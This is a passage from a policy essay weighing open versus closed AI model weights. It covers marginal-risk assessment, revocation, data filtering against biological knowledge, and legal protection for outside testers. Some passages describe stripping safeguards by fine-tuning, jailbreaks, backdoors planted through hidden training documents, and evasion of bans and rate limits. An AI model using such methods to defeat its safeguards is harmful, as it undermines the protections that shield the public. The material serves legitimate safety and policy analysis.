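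The Fable 5 episode is a useful test because outsiders, researchers at Amazon, found a weakness in a closed model using only prompts. Within three weeks Anthropic had changed the filter for every user, which no open-weight developer could have done. But the public had to choose between Anthropic's description of the weakness and the administration's. If the weights had been public, independent researchers could have measured what the model could do without its filters, though they still could not have tested the filters, which run on Anthropic's servers.

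The argument also extends to scrutinising other software, since open models let a bank or hospital search its own code for flaws without sending it to an AI company. EFF cites an open letter from security experts who complained that the June controls kept defenders from the best tools while their adversaries had models nearly as capable. This is a strong argument against sudden shutdowns but a weaker one for publishing weights, because a company can give defenders access to a closed model before other users. The company would then decide who counts as a defender, however.

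### Whom can a developer cut off?

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks the power to revoke access is overrated. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", partly because nobody can withdraw a model after its release. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) replies that revocation comes from the contract under which a company sells access through its servers, not from the model itself. Revocation therefore affects only that company's customers, and in his view the people Amodei fears "were never customers". They can use any of the two million open models already on Hugging Face, and most of the labs that publish the strongest weights are outside the US government's reach.

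The events of June gave him some support. Anthropic cut off access to a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Anyone running Kimi K2.7 on their own machines could keep using it, and it could write the same exploit demonstration.

But some dangerous people do use closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had banned accounts through which, it concluded, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The group was capable and chose a closed model despite the monitoring, which Anthropic then used to detect it. While closed models are ahead of open ones, a banned user loses capabilities that they can't get by downloading a model. At the gaps measured so far, that advantage lasts for months.

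Krikorian's argument gets stronger whenever an open-weight release narrows the gap. A safety researcher could agree but conclude instead that the next dangerous release should be stopped, because revocation loses its value only when someone publishes an equally capable model. Krikorian would reply that the United States can't stop it, which is a good objection to an American ban but doesn't show that the release is harmless.

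Companies other than the developer could also intervene. Kapoor and colleagues note that services which host open models for customers know which models they are running, and could work with developers to monitor them. NTIA likewise expected legal requests to work better against large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres. Neither measure would stop a government or a well-funded gang with its own hardware, or help with models that fit on a laptop.

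### Does restriction concentrate power?

Krikorian also wants people to look at who makes money from AI. He cites Mozilla's research that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the revenue. He notes that safety arguments against openness grew loudest around the time models became cheap, but grants that this isn't evidence of a conspiracy.

Kapoor and colleagues are concerned with another kind of power, that of a closed model's developer to decide alone what the model will refuse to do. Everyone who builds on the model has to accept that decision, whereas people who disagree with an open model's developer can change the model. Garcia and colleagues cite a precedent from antitrust law, a 1956 settlement in which the Bell System, which dominated American telephones, agreed to license its existing patents free of charge. This opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3%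 of all those in force in the United States, and the inventions that followed came mostly from small and young companies.

The June controls showed how restriction can narrow access. For a few days, the only outside organisations with Mythos 5 were those on a government-approved list. Mayer Brown reports that another developer released its new models first to a small group at the government's request, after sharing the participants' names with officials. Anthropic is now drafting a common standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards. It has named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners and invited other developers to join, but a small open-weight developer may well end up following rules that much larger companies wrote.

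Safety researchers take this argument seriously, and Seger calls it the clearest argument for open models. Their best reply is that open weights spread power over only part of the industry. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing. They estimate that the computing to train the Llama 2 models cost about $6 million (3.3 million hours of processor time at $1.80 an hour), which was already too much for most organisations. The public therefore depends on a few wealthy companies continuing to give models away, which they can stop doing. The Bell precedent has a similar limit. Garcia and colleagues cite economists who found that compulsory licensing fails when a dominant company has other ways to shut out rivals.

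Krikorian's own analysis weakens the objection to narrow restrictions. He argues that power is moving from the model to the harness, the software around the model that controls what it can access, remember and do. If so, keeping the weights of a few very dangerous models private may harm competition less than letting one company control the harness everyone uses.

Governments can also regulate or break up a monopoly after it forms, but they can't undo a model's release. This is an advantage of restricting first if the model is dangerous enough and governments can be trusted to act later. Digital-rights groups doubt the second condition, and a secret order against a single company did little to reassure them.

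### How to measure marginal risk

All of these arguments depend partly on how dangerous a given release is. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating its marginal risk. The Open Source Initiative promoted the method in *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, a post by one of the researchers.

Suppose a criminal gang with no one who can write exploits wants to break into a hospital through a publicly known browser flaw. The browser's maker has fixed the flaw, but the hospital hasn't installed the update. An analyst wants to know how much Z.ai increased the danger by publishing GLM-5.3.

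1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what they have. This gang can rent computers and follow instructions, but it can't turn a published flaw into a working attack. An intelligence service would need a separate analysis, because it already employs people who can.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Skilled criminals already study updates to work out what they fix, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed them. Free toolkits such as Metasploit contain ready-made attacks for many older flaws. The hospital was in danger before GLM-5.3, but mostly from people with more skill or from flaws with a published attack.
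3. Describe the existing defences. The hospital can install the update, and it may have other layers of protection that limit what an intruder can reach from one computer. Closed models add a defence of their own, since their developers can refuse the gang's requests and close its accounts.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome bug into a complete exploit about one time in eight, and the gang can keep trying. The model's safeguards were easy to bypass, and its predecessor was weaker. The release therefore seems to have given the gang an ability that it couldn't easily get before.
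5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. In this example the fix already exists, so prompt installation would remove most of the danger. AI can help the hospital find its outdated machines, but someone still has to update them, and some medical equipment is hard to update at all.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The tests used isolated targets, and a real hospital might notice repeated failed attacks. Nobody knows how many gangs lack only an exploit writer. By early October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

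On this evidence, the marginal risk is above zero, though nobody can yet quantify it, and it falls mainly on organisations that are slow to update.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues examined a similar case, the use of AI to find software flaws, and judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. But by the same method they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused documented harm and good defences were hard to find. They also found gaps in six of the seven earlier misuse studies they reviewed, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks.

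They warned that their cyber result assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The last assumption now looks doubtful. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

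Defenders did have better tools for part of 2026, but largely because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from everyone else. They had it for about four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The assumption that defenders would have better tools had made open models look safe in 2024, but it came to depend partly on a company keeping a model closed.

The choice of baseline also matters a great deal, because if analysts compare each release only with the one before, every step can look small while the total danger grows. Companies with closed models can use this kind of comparison too. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June by showing that weaker models could do the same things, and the first criterion in its proposed jailbreak standard is how far a technique takes someone beyond existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method, which doesn't weigh a release's benefits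 against its risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### What NTIA concluded, and whether it has held

President Biden ordered a study of open weights in October 2023, and NTIA received 332 comments before it reported in July 2024. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open weights than for closed models, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. It included the last condition because a new law can't recall old models. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another, a point that defenders of openness quote less often.

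Public Knowledge urged NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the extra risk that openness creates, and to favour rules that are clear, flexible and lighter for small developers. It warned against burdening general-purpose tools because some people might misuse them. But its comments, written by Garcia and colleagues, also used "marginal" to mean small. They asserted that open models "generally present only marginal risks", which assumed that the extra risk was small when NTIA was supposed to determine its size.

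NTIA found too little evidence to say either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring and said the government should be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. In an accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised against restrictions only for "currently available systems". Public Knowledge welcomed the report as "an important policy landmark" and stressed the lack of evidence for restrictions, though it also supported monitoring.

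NTIA's conclusion has held up well as a judgement about the models of 2024, but its findings on cyberattacks are out of date. The agency thought that open models might help attackers most with phishing, and that hackers might not adopt them for more technical work. Two years later, an open-weight model could write working exploits. NTIA had also found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. By 2025, Anthropic was no longer confident that this was true of its own closed model, Opus 4.

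NTIA's advice on monitoring looks better in hindsight. It suggested tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones and treating closed models' abilities as an early warning, since open models would probably match them "within months or years". Anyone who followed this advice would have taken Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a sign that an open-weight equivalent was coming, and one came in August.

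NTIA also feared that evidence of danger might arrive only after a release. Governments have since shown that they can sometimes get it earlier. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 after it launched as an online service on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations. For GLM-5.3, however, CAISI published its assessment after the weights were out. Policymakers can no longer cite NTIA's 2024 findings as proof that the best open-weight models add little risk, though this evidence does not show that the government should now restrict open weights.

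### What EFF asked Congress to do instead

On 4 June 2026, eight days before the Commerce Department's letter, EFF's Matthew Guariglia testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In his written testimony, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), he opposed limits on which models companies may release as "neither appropriate nor necessary". He wanted companies to be able to publish new models without asking the government's permission. EFF took a softer position later that month, when it acknowledged that limited regulation might become necessary.

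Guariglia asked first that the government disclose the software flaws it discovers and help to fix them. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret to use them for spying. His example is EternalBlue, an attack tool that the National Security Agency developed and other attackers later obtained and used. He argues that secrecy is becoming less valuable because AI makes flaws easier to find, so several people are more likely to find the same one independently.

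Guariglia also wants the government to shorten what he calls the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it is installed. In March 2017, for example, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, but in May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disrupt British hospitals that had not installed the fix. Guariglia recommends that agencies keep accurate lists of their systems, update them promptly and retire software that nobody maintains. Over the longer term, he wants public funding for critical software written in memory-safe programming languages, which automatically prevent certain common errors. The older languages C and C++ lack this protection, and he attributes at least 65% of software vulnerabilities to its absence.

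Safety researchers have little reason to oppose these measures, and most of the measures would help whether or not governments restrict open weights. In the hospital example, a shorter patch gap would do more good than a ban on the next model, because the gang already has GLM-5.3. However, the measures are slow, and Guariglia accepts that some systems may be impossible to patch. His claim that hardening government systems can deal with AI's security risks also leaves out private companies, which run many of the systems that criminals attack.

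The hearing was about computer security, so Guariglia had no particular reason to discuss biology. But biological misuse worries Amodei most, and faster software updates would do nothing to address it. Anyone who opposes all limits on releases would have to explain what should replace those limits for biology.

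## Does making a model fully open help safety research?

Developers could limit biological risk by publishing models that never learned the dangerous parts of biology. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AISI tried this in 2025 by removing hazardous text from the training data. They needed control of the data to do this, and anyone checking a similar claim by another developer would want to see that developer's data. Somebody who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets its 2.8 trillion parameters but not the text it was trained on. How much the missing data matters depends on the research question.

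### What weights show on their own

With a model's weights, a researcher can run it without the developer's filters or permission, inspect the calculations that lead to an answer, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Because a downloaded copy doesn't change, the researcher can also repeat a test years later. A closed service allows little of this. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, told NTIA that open weights help people develop safety benchmarks. Its safety working group includes companies that publish weights and companies that don't.

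Weights are less useful for explaining why a model behaves as it does. The Open Source Initiative argues that people need the code and the training data, or a good description of that data, to work out where an answer came from and whether to trust it. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 seemed to find some planted bugs by recalling the original code. With the training data, Irregular could have looked up which code the model had seen. The training code would show what the developer filtered out. Checkpoints would show when an ability appeared during training and what data the model had just been trained on.

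### Memorising and forgetting in Olmo

The Open Source Initiative argues that some research needs full openness, and gives the example of a study that added new information during the training of Ai2's Olmo and tracked whether the model retained it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 120 passages of invented facts, including one about the fortieth government of Mars, so that Olmo could not already have been trained on them. They then resumed training from versions of Olmo that Ai2 had saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They used Olmo's original data and settings but added the invented passages. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for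 word or in paraphrase.

After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of each of 1,800 test sentences. Some copied a sentence from a passage, some reworded one, and some required the model to combine several facts.

Every exposure made the correct endings more likely, but the gain then faded. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting by the share of the gain that remained. If the log probability was −8 before training on a passage, peaked at −6 and later fell to −7, the model had kept half of its gain. This share fell in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

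Word-for-word repetition gave the largest immediate gains, but these gains faded faster than those from paraphrases, and after 2,000 steps the two were about equal. A model with 7 billion parameters learned more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. Surprisingly, versions of Olmo already trained on more text learned no faster than earlier versions.

Chang and colleagues suggest that if a fact appears too rarely in training, a model forgets it between exposures and never learns it, however long training continues. If this holds for dangerous facts, a developer would not have to remove every mention from the training data to keep a model from learning them. But this is a hypothesis based on harmless fiction and fairly small models.

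With only the finished weights, the team could have fine-tuned Olmo on the passages and tracked how its recall of them declined, but could not have compared stages of training or resumed the original run. The researchers say they chose Olmo because Ai2 had published the checkpoints, the record of which text went into each training step, and the state of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights). The Open Source AI Definition doesn't clearly oblige developers to publish intermediate checkpoints, so a model could meet the definition and still lack the checkpoints this experiment required.

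### Is a description of the data enough?

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI lets developers describe training data that they can't legally share, instead of releasing it. This exception was the most disputed part of the definition when the Initiative released it in October 2024.

Critics in the free-software community wanted developers to release the data itself. The Free Software Foundation said that month that it could not call a machine-learning application free unless its users had the usual freedoms over the training data and the scripts that process it. It granted that a developer might have good moral reasons to withhold medical records, and that people might be right to use the resulting system, but it would still call that system nonfree. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, objected that the public could not reproduce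 the work of a developer who withheld data. The Open Source Initiative replied that privacy and copyright laws differ between countries, and that a strict rule would confine open-source AI to the few fields where developers can share everything.

An auditor with a model's full training data can search it for papers about making viruses more infectious, count the copies and read whatever the developer's filter missed. Someone with enough computing power could also retrain the model without those papers and compare the two versions.

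The auditor might learn from a detailed account and the code that the developer downloaded every open-access medical paper up to a certain date and ran a particular filter on them. The auditor could then download the same papers, run the same filter and get a fairly good estimate. This works less well for web pages that have since changed, and not at all for private documents. Even if outsiders rebuilt the model from the account, their version might lack the one document that caused the problem.

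A description of the training data is also only as reliable as the developer is honest. Someone who planted a few hundred documents to make a model misbehave when given a secret phrase would be unlikely to list them. An auditor would have some chance of finding them in the full data, but almost none with only a description.

The critics' rule is therefore better for auditing any model that meets it, but fewer models would. A hospital that trains a model on patient records could meet the Open Source Initiative's rule by giving auditors a detailed account of its training data, but under the stricter rule it would have no reason to try. Mozilla's survey of sixteen notable open releases found none with even the detailed account, so the dispute is still mostly theoretical for the best-known models.

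### Models that never learned the dangerous parts

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by EleutherAI and AISI, shows what a developer can do by controlling the training data. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from the full dataset. For the others, a simple program first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats.

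The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training and 9% of those in a shorter final stage. Many of them must have been harmless. A milder filter used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed only about 5% of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The team tested the result with a public multiple-choice exam on weapons-related biology, whose questions are harmless in themselves. It first had to remove bad questions, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on this exam but about as well on general knowledge.

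The team then fine-tuned the models as an attacker might, using up to 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden topics over about 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the comparison models. They also still lacked knowledge of those topics after the team fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid the other safeguards. This would help a business that wants to adapt a model without accidentally weakening its safeguards.

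The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so computing cost alone would not stop anyone. O'Brien and colleagues think finding the right text would be harder, since the exam's creators reported spending over $200,000 on it and its collection of documents. But nobody knows how much truly dangerous text an attacker would need.

Filtering also fails if the attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant paper's abstract in the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of such topics helped, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team points out that someone who can already find the right paper may not gain much from the model. That is true of simple facts, but a capable model might still help someone understand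 or use the paper.

The models in the study were too weak to be dangerous, and the exam tested facts rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Later researchers have tried to improve on filtering with a safer stand-in, teaching models biology but not medicine.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after about one seven-thousandth of the training. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as models grew, which is encouraging because the models that matter most are far bigger. But Rathi and Radford warn that models that learn efficiently might pick up a subject from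 a few examples that a filter misses, which would count against the hope that models forget facts they rarely see in training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them. To restore the missing knowledge in a model of about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone, but that was still only 2.1 million tokens, roughly the length of twenty books.

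Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the original Deep Ignorance models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or reverse after an easy change that left its initial behaviour the same. The 10,000-step result therefore measured resistance to particular attacks, and a developer should not rely on it as a guarantee.

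That correction is a good argument for openness. EleutherAI had published the filtered and unfiltered models, so Rosati's team could test them without asking permission. Companies that filter the training data for their leading models have shared much less with outsiders. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filter worked. Casper and colleagues report that filtering apparently failed in one test involving OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but missing details make it hard to compare that test with those where filtering succeeded. They also think filtering may not suit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

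Full openness can make a filter less effective, however. If an attacker's main obstacle is finding the right text, a developer who published everything the filter removed would supply it. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld a dataset of filtered text as a precaution. The Open Source AI Definition covers the data a developer trained on, so it doesn't require anyone to publish the discarded text. It does require the filtering code, which shows what the developer thought was dangerous. The definition exempts training data only for legal reasons, so a developer who trained on hazardous text and could lawfully share it would have to publish it to qualify.

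### Training sets that anyone may share

Copyright is another obstacle to publishing training data. Rights holders used US takedown notices to get an earlier EleutherAI dataset, the Pile, removed from the web. Researchers can avoid this by training only on text that anyone may copy.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, all of it in the public domain or under a licence that allows any use. The team included people from EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Ai2. The text came from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, British parliamentary debates and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. The Library of Congress, the Biodiversity Heritage Library and members of HathiTrust, a shared digital library, contributed old books.

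People often repost copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant. The team therefore left out sources whose licence labels it didn't trust, and checked the thousand websites that supplied the most text by hand. It also avoided text written by AI models, because nobody had settled whether a licence on such text is valid.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on the collection. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat models of similar size and training, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was good at science questions and code but worse at everyday common sense, possibly because the collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2, although the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese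 model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than either on most benchmarks.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) made another 242 billion tokens available from nearly a million public-domain volumes in Harvard Library's collections, which Google had scanned for Google Books. Google helped the team retrieve the files and made it possible to release them, HathiTrust gave guidance, and Microsoft and OpenAI supported the work with unrestricted gifts. Harvard did not release a language model with the books, so Comma is the better guide to how well models trained on such text perform. The collection contains less than half as much text as each Deep Ignorance model was trained on, and under 1% of the amount used to train Qwen3 8B.

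Text that anyone may share is therefore enough to train models that researchers can study completely, but not yet models that compete with the best. The Open Forum for Artificial Intelligence (2025), a university-led coalition that includes the Open Source Initiative and Creative Commons, asked the US government to invest in more open datasets, including work by libraries. Ai2 (2025) asked the government to fund institutions that share models, data and code.

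An open licence doesn't mean a text is harmless. When Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, they filtered out offensive language and personal details such as phone numbers, but not hazardous science. The medical papers that Glarou and Jaggi used to attack their own models came from this dataset.

### What the two camps have worked on together

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held a meeting in San Francisco on openness and safety, the day before a gathering of government AI safety institutes. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) lists more than 45 participants, none of them from a library. The participants included EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, Sayash Kapoor, people from Hugging Face, Meta and Google DeepMind, and an adviser to the US government's AI Safety Institute.

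The group's research agenda covers five subjects:

- harms that existing definitions of AI safety leave out
- safety tools for people who build on open models
- programs that detect harmful content
- the risks of AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text
- ways for the public to influence how developers make AI safe

The part on programs that detect harmful content is the most practical. Participants complained that developers have no standard way to compare these programs and that many work poorly outside Western languages and cultures. They wanted open programs that anyone could adapt, and a "cookbook" for developers who aren't safety specialists.

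Most of this would help people who already want their systems to be safe, since anyone else can leave the filters out. The participants were also more concerned with present harms, including military uses of AI and unfair decisions about public benefits. Mozilla's summary doesn't mention biological weapons. The agenda complements the work on tamper resistance but can't replace it.

The 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues addresses the safety researchers' main worries more directly. Its authors include Elizabeth Seger, Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani and people from AISI, Hugging Face and the Center for AI Safety, so they represent much of the range of views in the dispute over weights. They describe 16 unsolved technical problems and conclude that openness about "research, methods, and evaluations – not just weights" will be key to managing the risks. For example, they knew of only one leading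 open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing before release whether it could be fine-tuned for harm. Other developers could run and publish such tests without revealing any training data.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Someone can test a downloaded model on their own computer without an account. Testers of closed models need accounts, which companies can close, and some worry that companies will ban or sue them. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test models in good faith. Kapoor and Bommasani helped write the proposal behind it.

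US copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can grant exemptions. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers sought one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. Such research includes testing for bias and harmful content as well as security flaws.

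IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the request failed, but the reasons for the refusal helped testers. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office saw no need to exempt several common techniques because Section 1201 doesn't forbid them. These were using prompts that get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a person can send requests. Testers may still face liability if they break encryption for purposes other than security or violate a separate anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

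The center names academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, which promotes legal protection for security research, among those who sought protection. The Department of Justice and members of Congress also sent letters calling for it. The center names no library association or digital-rights group, but some may be among the unnamed "other allies" it mentions.

Researchers who mine text did better in the same round, which expanded their exemptions, according to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Librarians have long supported the cause those exemptions serve. Text miners and AI testers both want to examine material without asking its owner, so library groups would have a natural reason to support AI testers too.

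They may get another chance soon. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the latest requests into ten classes and gives supporters until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. If one of the classes covers AI testing, library groups could back it, and opponents would have until February 2027 to respond.

### When supervised access would be enough

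The Open Forum for Artificial Intelligence asked the government to study how open AI must be for people to evaluate its risks. The level of openness needed probably depends on the kind of research.

Supervised access to private or hazardous data could be nearly as useful as publishing it. An auditor could run searches on the developer's computers to learn whether a document was in the training data, and how often, without receiving private material such as patient records. Retraining the model on altered data would be harder to arrange, because the developer would have to provide a lot of computing power as well as access.

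Researchers who study how easily a model's safeguards can be removed don't always need to download its weights. A company can offer a service that lets outsiders fine-tune a closed model and test the result. Casper and colleagues describe such services as a possible step before full release, because the developer can see how people modify the model while it can still change its release plans. They also discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's servers and releasing the rest, but attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another method would let people run an encrypted model on their own machines, but current versions can handle only very small models, with tens of millions of parameters.

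Supervised access is a good substitute only if the developer keeps the same version available and lets researchers publish whatever they find. Someone other than the developer should also have a say in who gets access. Rosati's team used models that anyone could download to contradict a well-known result more than a year after it appeared. A company with a product to defend might have been slow to approve that project, or might have retired the model by then.

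For small models there is little reason to accept these conditions. Comma, the Deep Ignorance models and the versions of Olmo that Chang and colleagues used all have about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and publishing them adds little to anyone's ability to cause harm. But researchers can't learn everything from small models. Rathi and Radford studied medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Researchers who want to measure those abilities directly need the most capable models, which are also the riskiest to publish. Supervised access makes most sense for those models, provided the developer lets researchers fine-tune the model and inspect its inner workings, as well as ask it questions.

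## Why do libraries defend text mining and AI training?

The Deep Ignorance team had to copy its training data before it could remove dangerous biology from it. Copyright gives authors and publishers control over copying, so people who analyse text by computer need permission or a legal exception. Librarians were asking for exceptions years before ChatGPT, mainly for researchers who wanted to search large collections for patterns, a practice called text and data mining (TDM). The main library groups now make much the same argument for AI training, which puts them on the side of AI companies against many authors and publishers.

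### Why a computer has to copy what it reads

A medical researcher might want to know which genes are linked to which drugs in 10,000 heart disease articles that a university library licenses. Reading them at fifteen minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A program could finish in about a day by downloading each article, converting it to plain text, finding the names of genes and drugs, and counting how often each pair appears in the same sentence. The researcher would get a table of names and numbers that contains none of the articles' prose.

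A person can read a printed article without copying it, but a text-mining program must make at least two full copies, the download and the plain text. The researcher will also want to keep them so that others can check the results. Nobody owns the fact that a gene and a drug appear together in an article, but the copying needed to discover it can infringe copyright. In a 2013 statement, IFLA, the international library federation, called such copies incidental. It argued for a right to mine partly because lawmakers had not designed copyright with this technology in mind.

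The researcher could instead ask the publishers for permission, but that might mean negotiating fifty contracts, and if six publishers refuse, the table will have gaps for reasons unrelated to medicine. Many large publishers reply that they already let subscribers mine articles through their own download services. That solves the problem for their articles if the researcher accepts their terms, but it doesn't help a historian who wants to mine newspapers from the 1930s and can't find out who owns them.

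IFLA argued that people should be free to share what they learn from mining, provided their results don't substitute for the original works. The table of genes and drugs easily meets that condition, but a chatbot trained on the same articles might not if students asked it questions instead of reading the articles.

### What library groups claim for AI training

IFLA's governing board agreed a statement on copyright and AI in April 2025. IFLA wants libraries to campaign for broader research exceptions where national law doesn't support the ways they use AI. These exceptions would cover mining, "including for the training of AI", but the material must be "legally accessed or acquired", so the statement doesn't support training on pirated books. Apart from research itself, IFLA's main reason for wanting wide access is that models trained on a narrow selection of sources are more likely to be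 biased.

In the United States, the American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) lobby on copyright together as the Library Copyright Alliance. Its principles on AI, from July 2023, go further than IFLA's statement. The alliance held that Congress didn't need to change the law and that copying works to train large language models is generally fair use, the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. It treated a model's output separately. If a model writes something substantially similar to a particular novel, the novelist can still sue.

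The alliance also argued that developers should not have to pay for training, because a model learns from tens of millions of works and each contributes almost nothing. This is its weakest argument, since small sums can still be owed. Music services, for example, pay a fraction of a cent for each play. A better reason not to require payment is that it would be difficult to find and pay millions of owners, many of them unknown.

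American librarians have a particular stake in fair use because they helped establish how it applies to computers. The Authors Guild sued HathiTrust, the shared digital library, over its scans of millions of books. In 2014 an appeals court held that copying whole books to make them searchable was fair use. The same court ruled similarly on Google Books the next year. AI companies now rely on these rulings, and librarians fear that a judge who wants to restrict them could weaken the rule that protects libraries' own search and mining projects.

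### Ten thousand articles under three legal systems

If several of the heart disease publishers forbid automated downloading in their licences, the researcher can ignore that term in some countries but not in others.

In the United States, a judge would weigh four factors:

1. The purpose of the use. The researcher copies the articles to count words in them, which is close to what the court approved in the HathiTrust case.
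2. The nature of the works. Scientific articles are mostly factual, and copyright protects factual writing less strongly than fiction.
3. The amount copied. The program copies every article in full, but it couldn't do the count otherwise.
4. The effect on the market. Nobody will cancel a journal subscription because they have a table of gene and drug names.

The researcher would very probably win a copyright case. But a publisher could sue the university for breach of contract or cut off its access, because US copyright law has no general rule against licence terms that forbid fair use. Librarians call it contract override when a licence term forbids something the law would otherwise allow. IFLA's *Protecting Exceptions Against Contract Override* explains that libraries often sign such contracts without negotiation, and must then check each one before they preserve, lend or copy anything.

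Technical locks are a second obstacle. The US exemption that lets academics break them for text mining covers only works that the university owns or has licensed without a time limit, so it excludes works held under an ordinary annual subscription.

The same researcher in the European Union could go ahead. Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, including libraries, copy works they have lawful access to in order to mine them for scientific research. ALLEA (2026), the European federation of academies of sciences and humanities, stresses that every member state must provide this exception and that contracts cannot override it. The publishers' ban on automated downloading would therefore have no force. They could still limit download speeds to protect their servers, but could not use this as a pretext for preventing the research.

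Article 4 covers everyone else, for any purpose, including profit, but it is much weaker. Rights holders can opt out, usually through a notice that software can read, and the directive does not stop them from forbidding mining by contract. If the researcher leaves the university to start a company and subscribes to the same articles, a publisher can forbid the researcher to run the same program on them. ALLEA points out that Article 3 also leaves out scholars without an institution, citizen scientists and investigative journalists. It wants the EU to extend the exception to anyone who does genuine scientific research.

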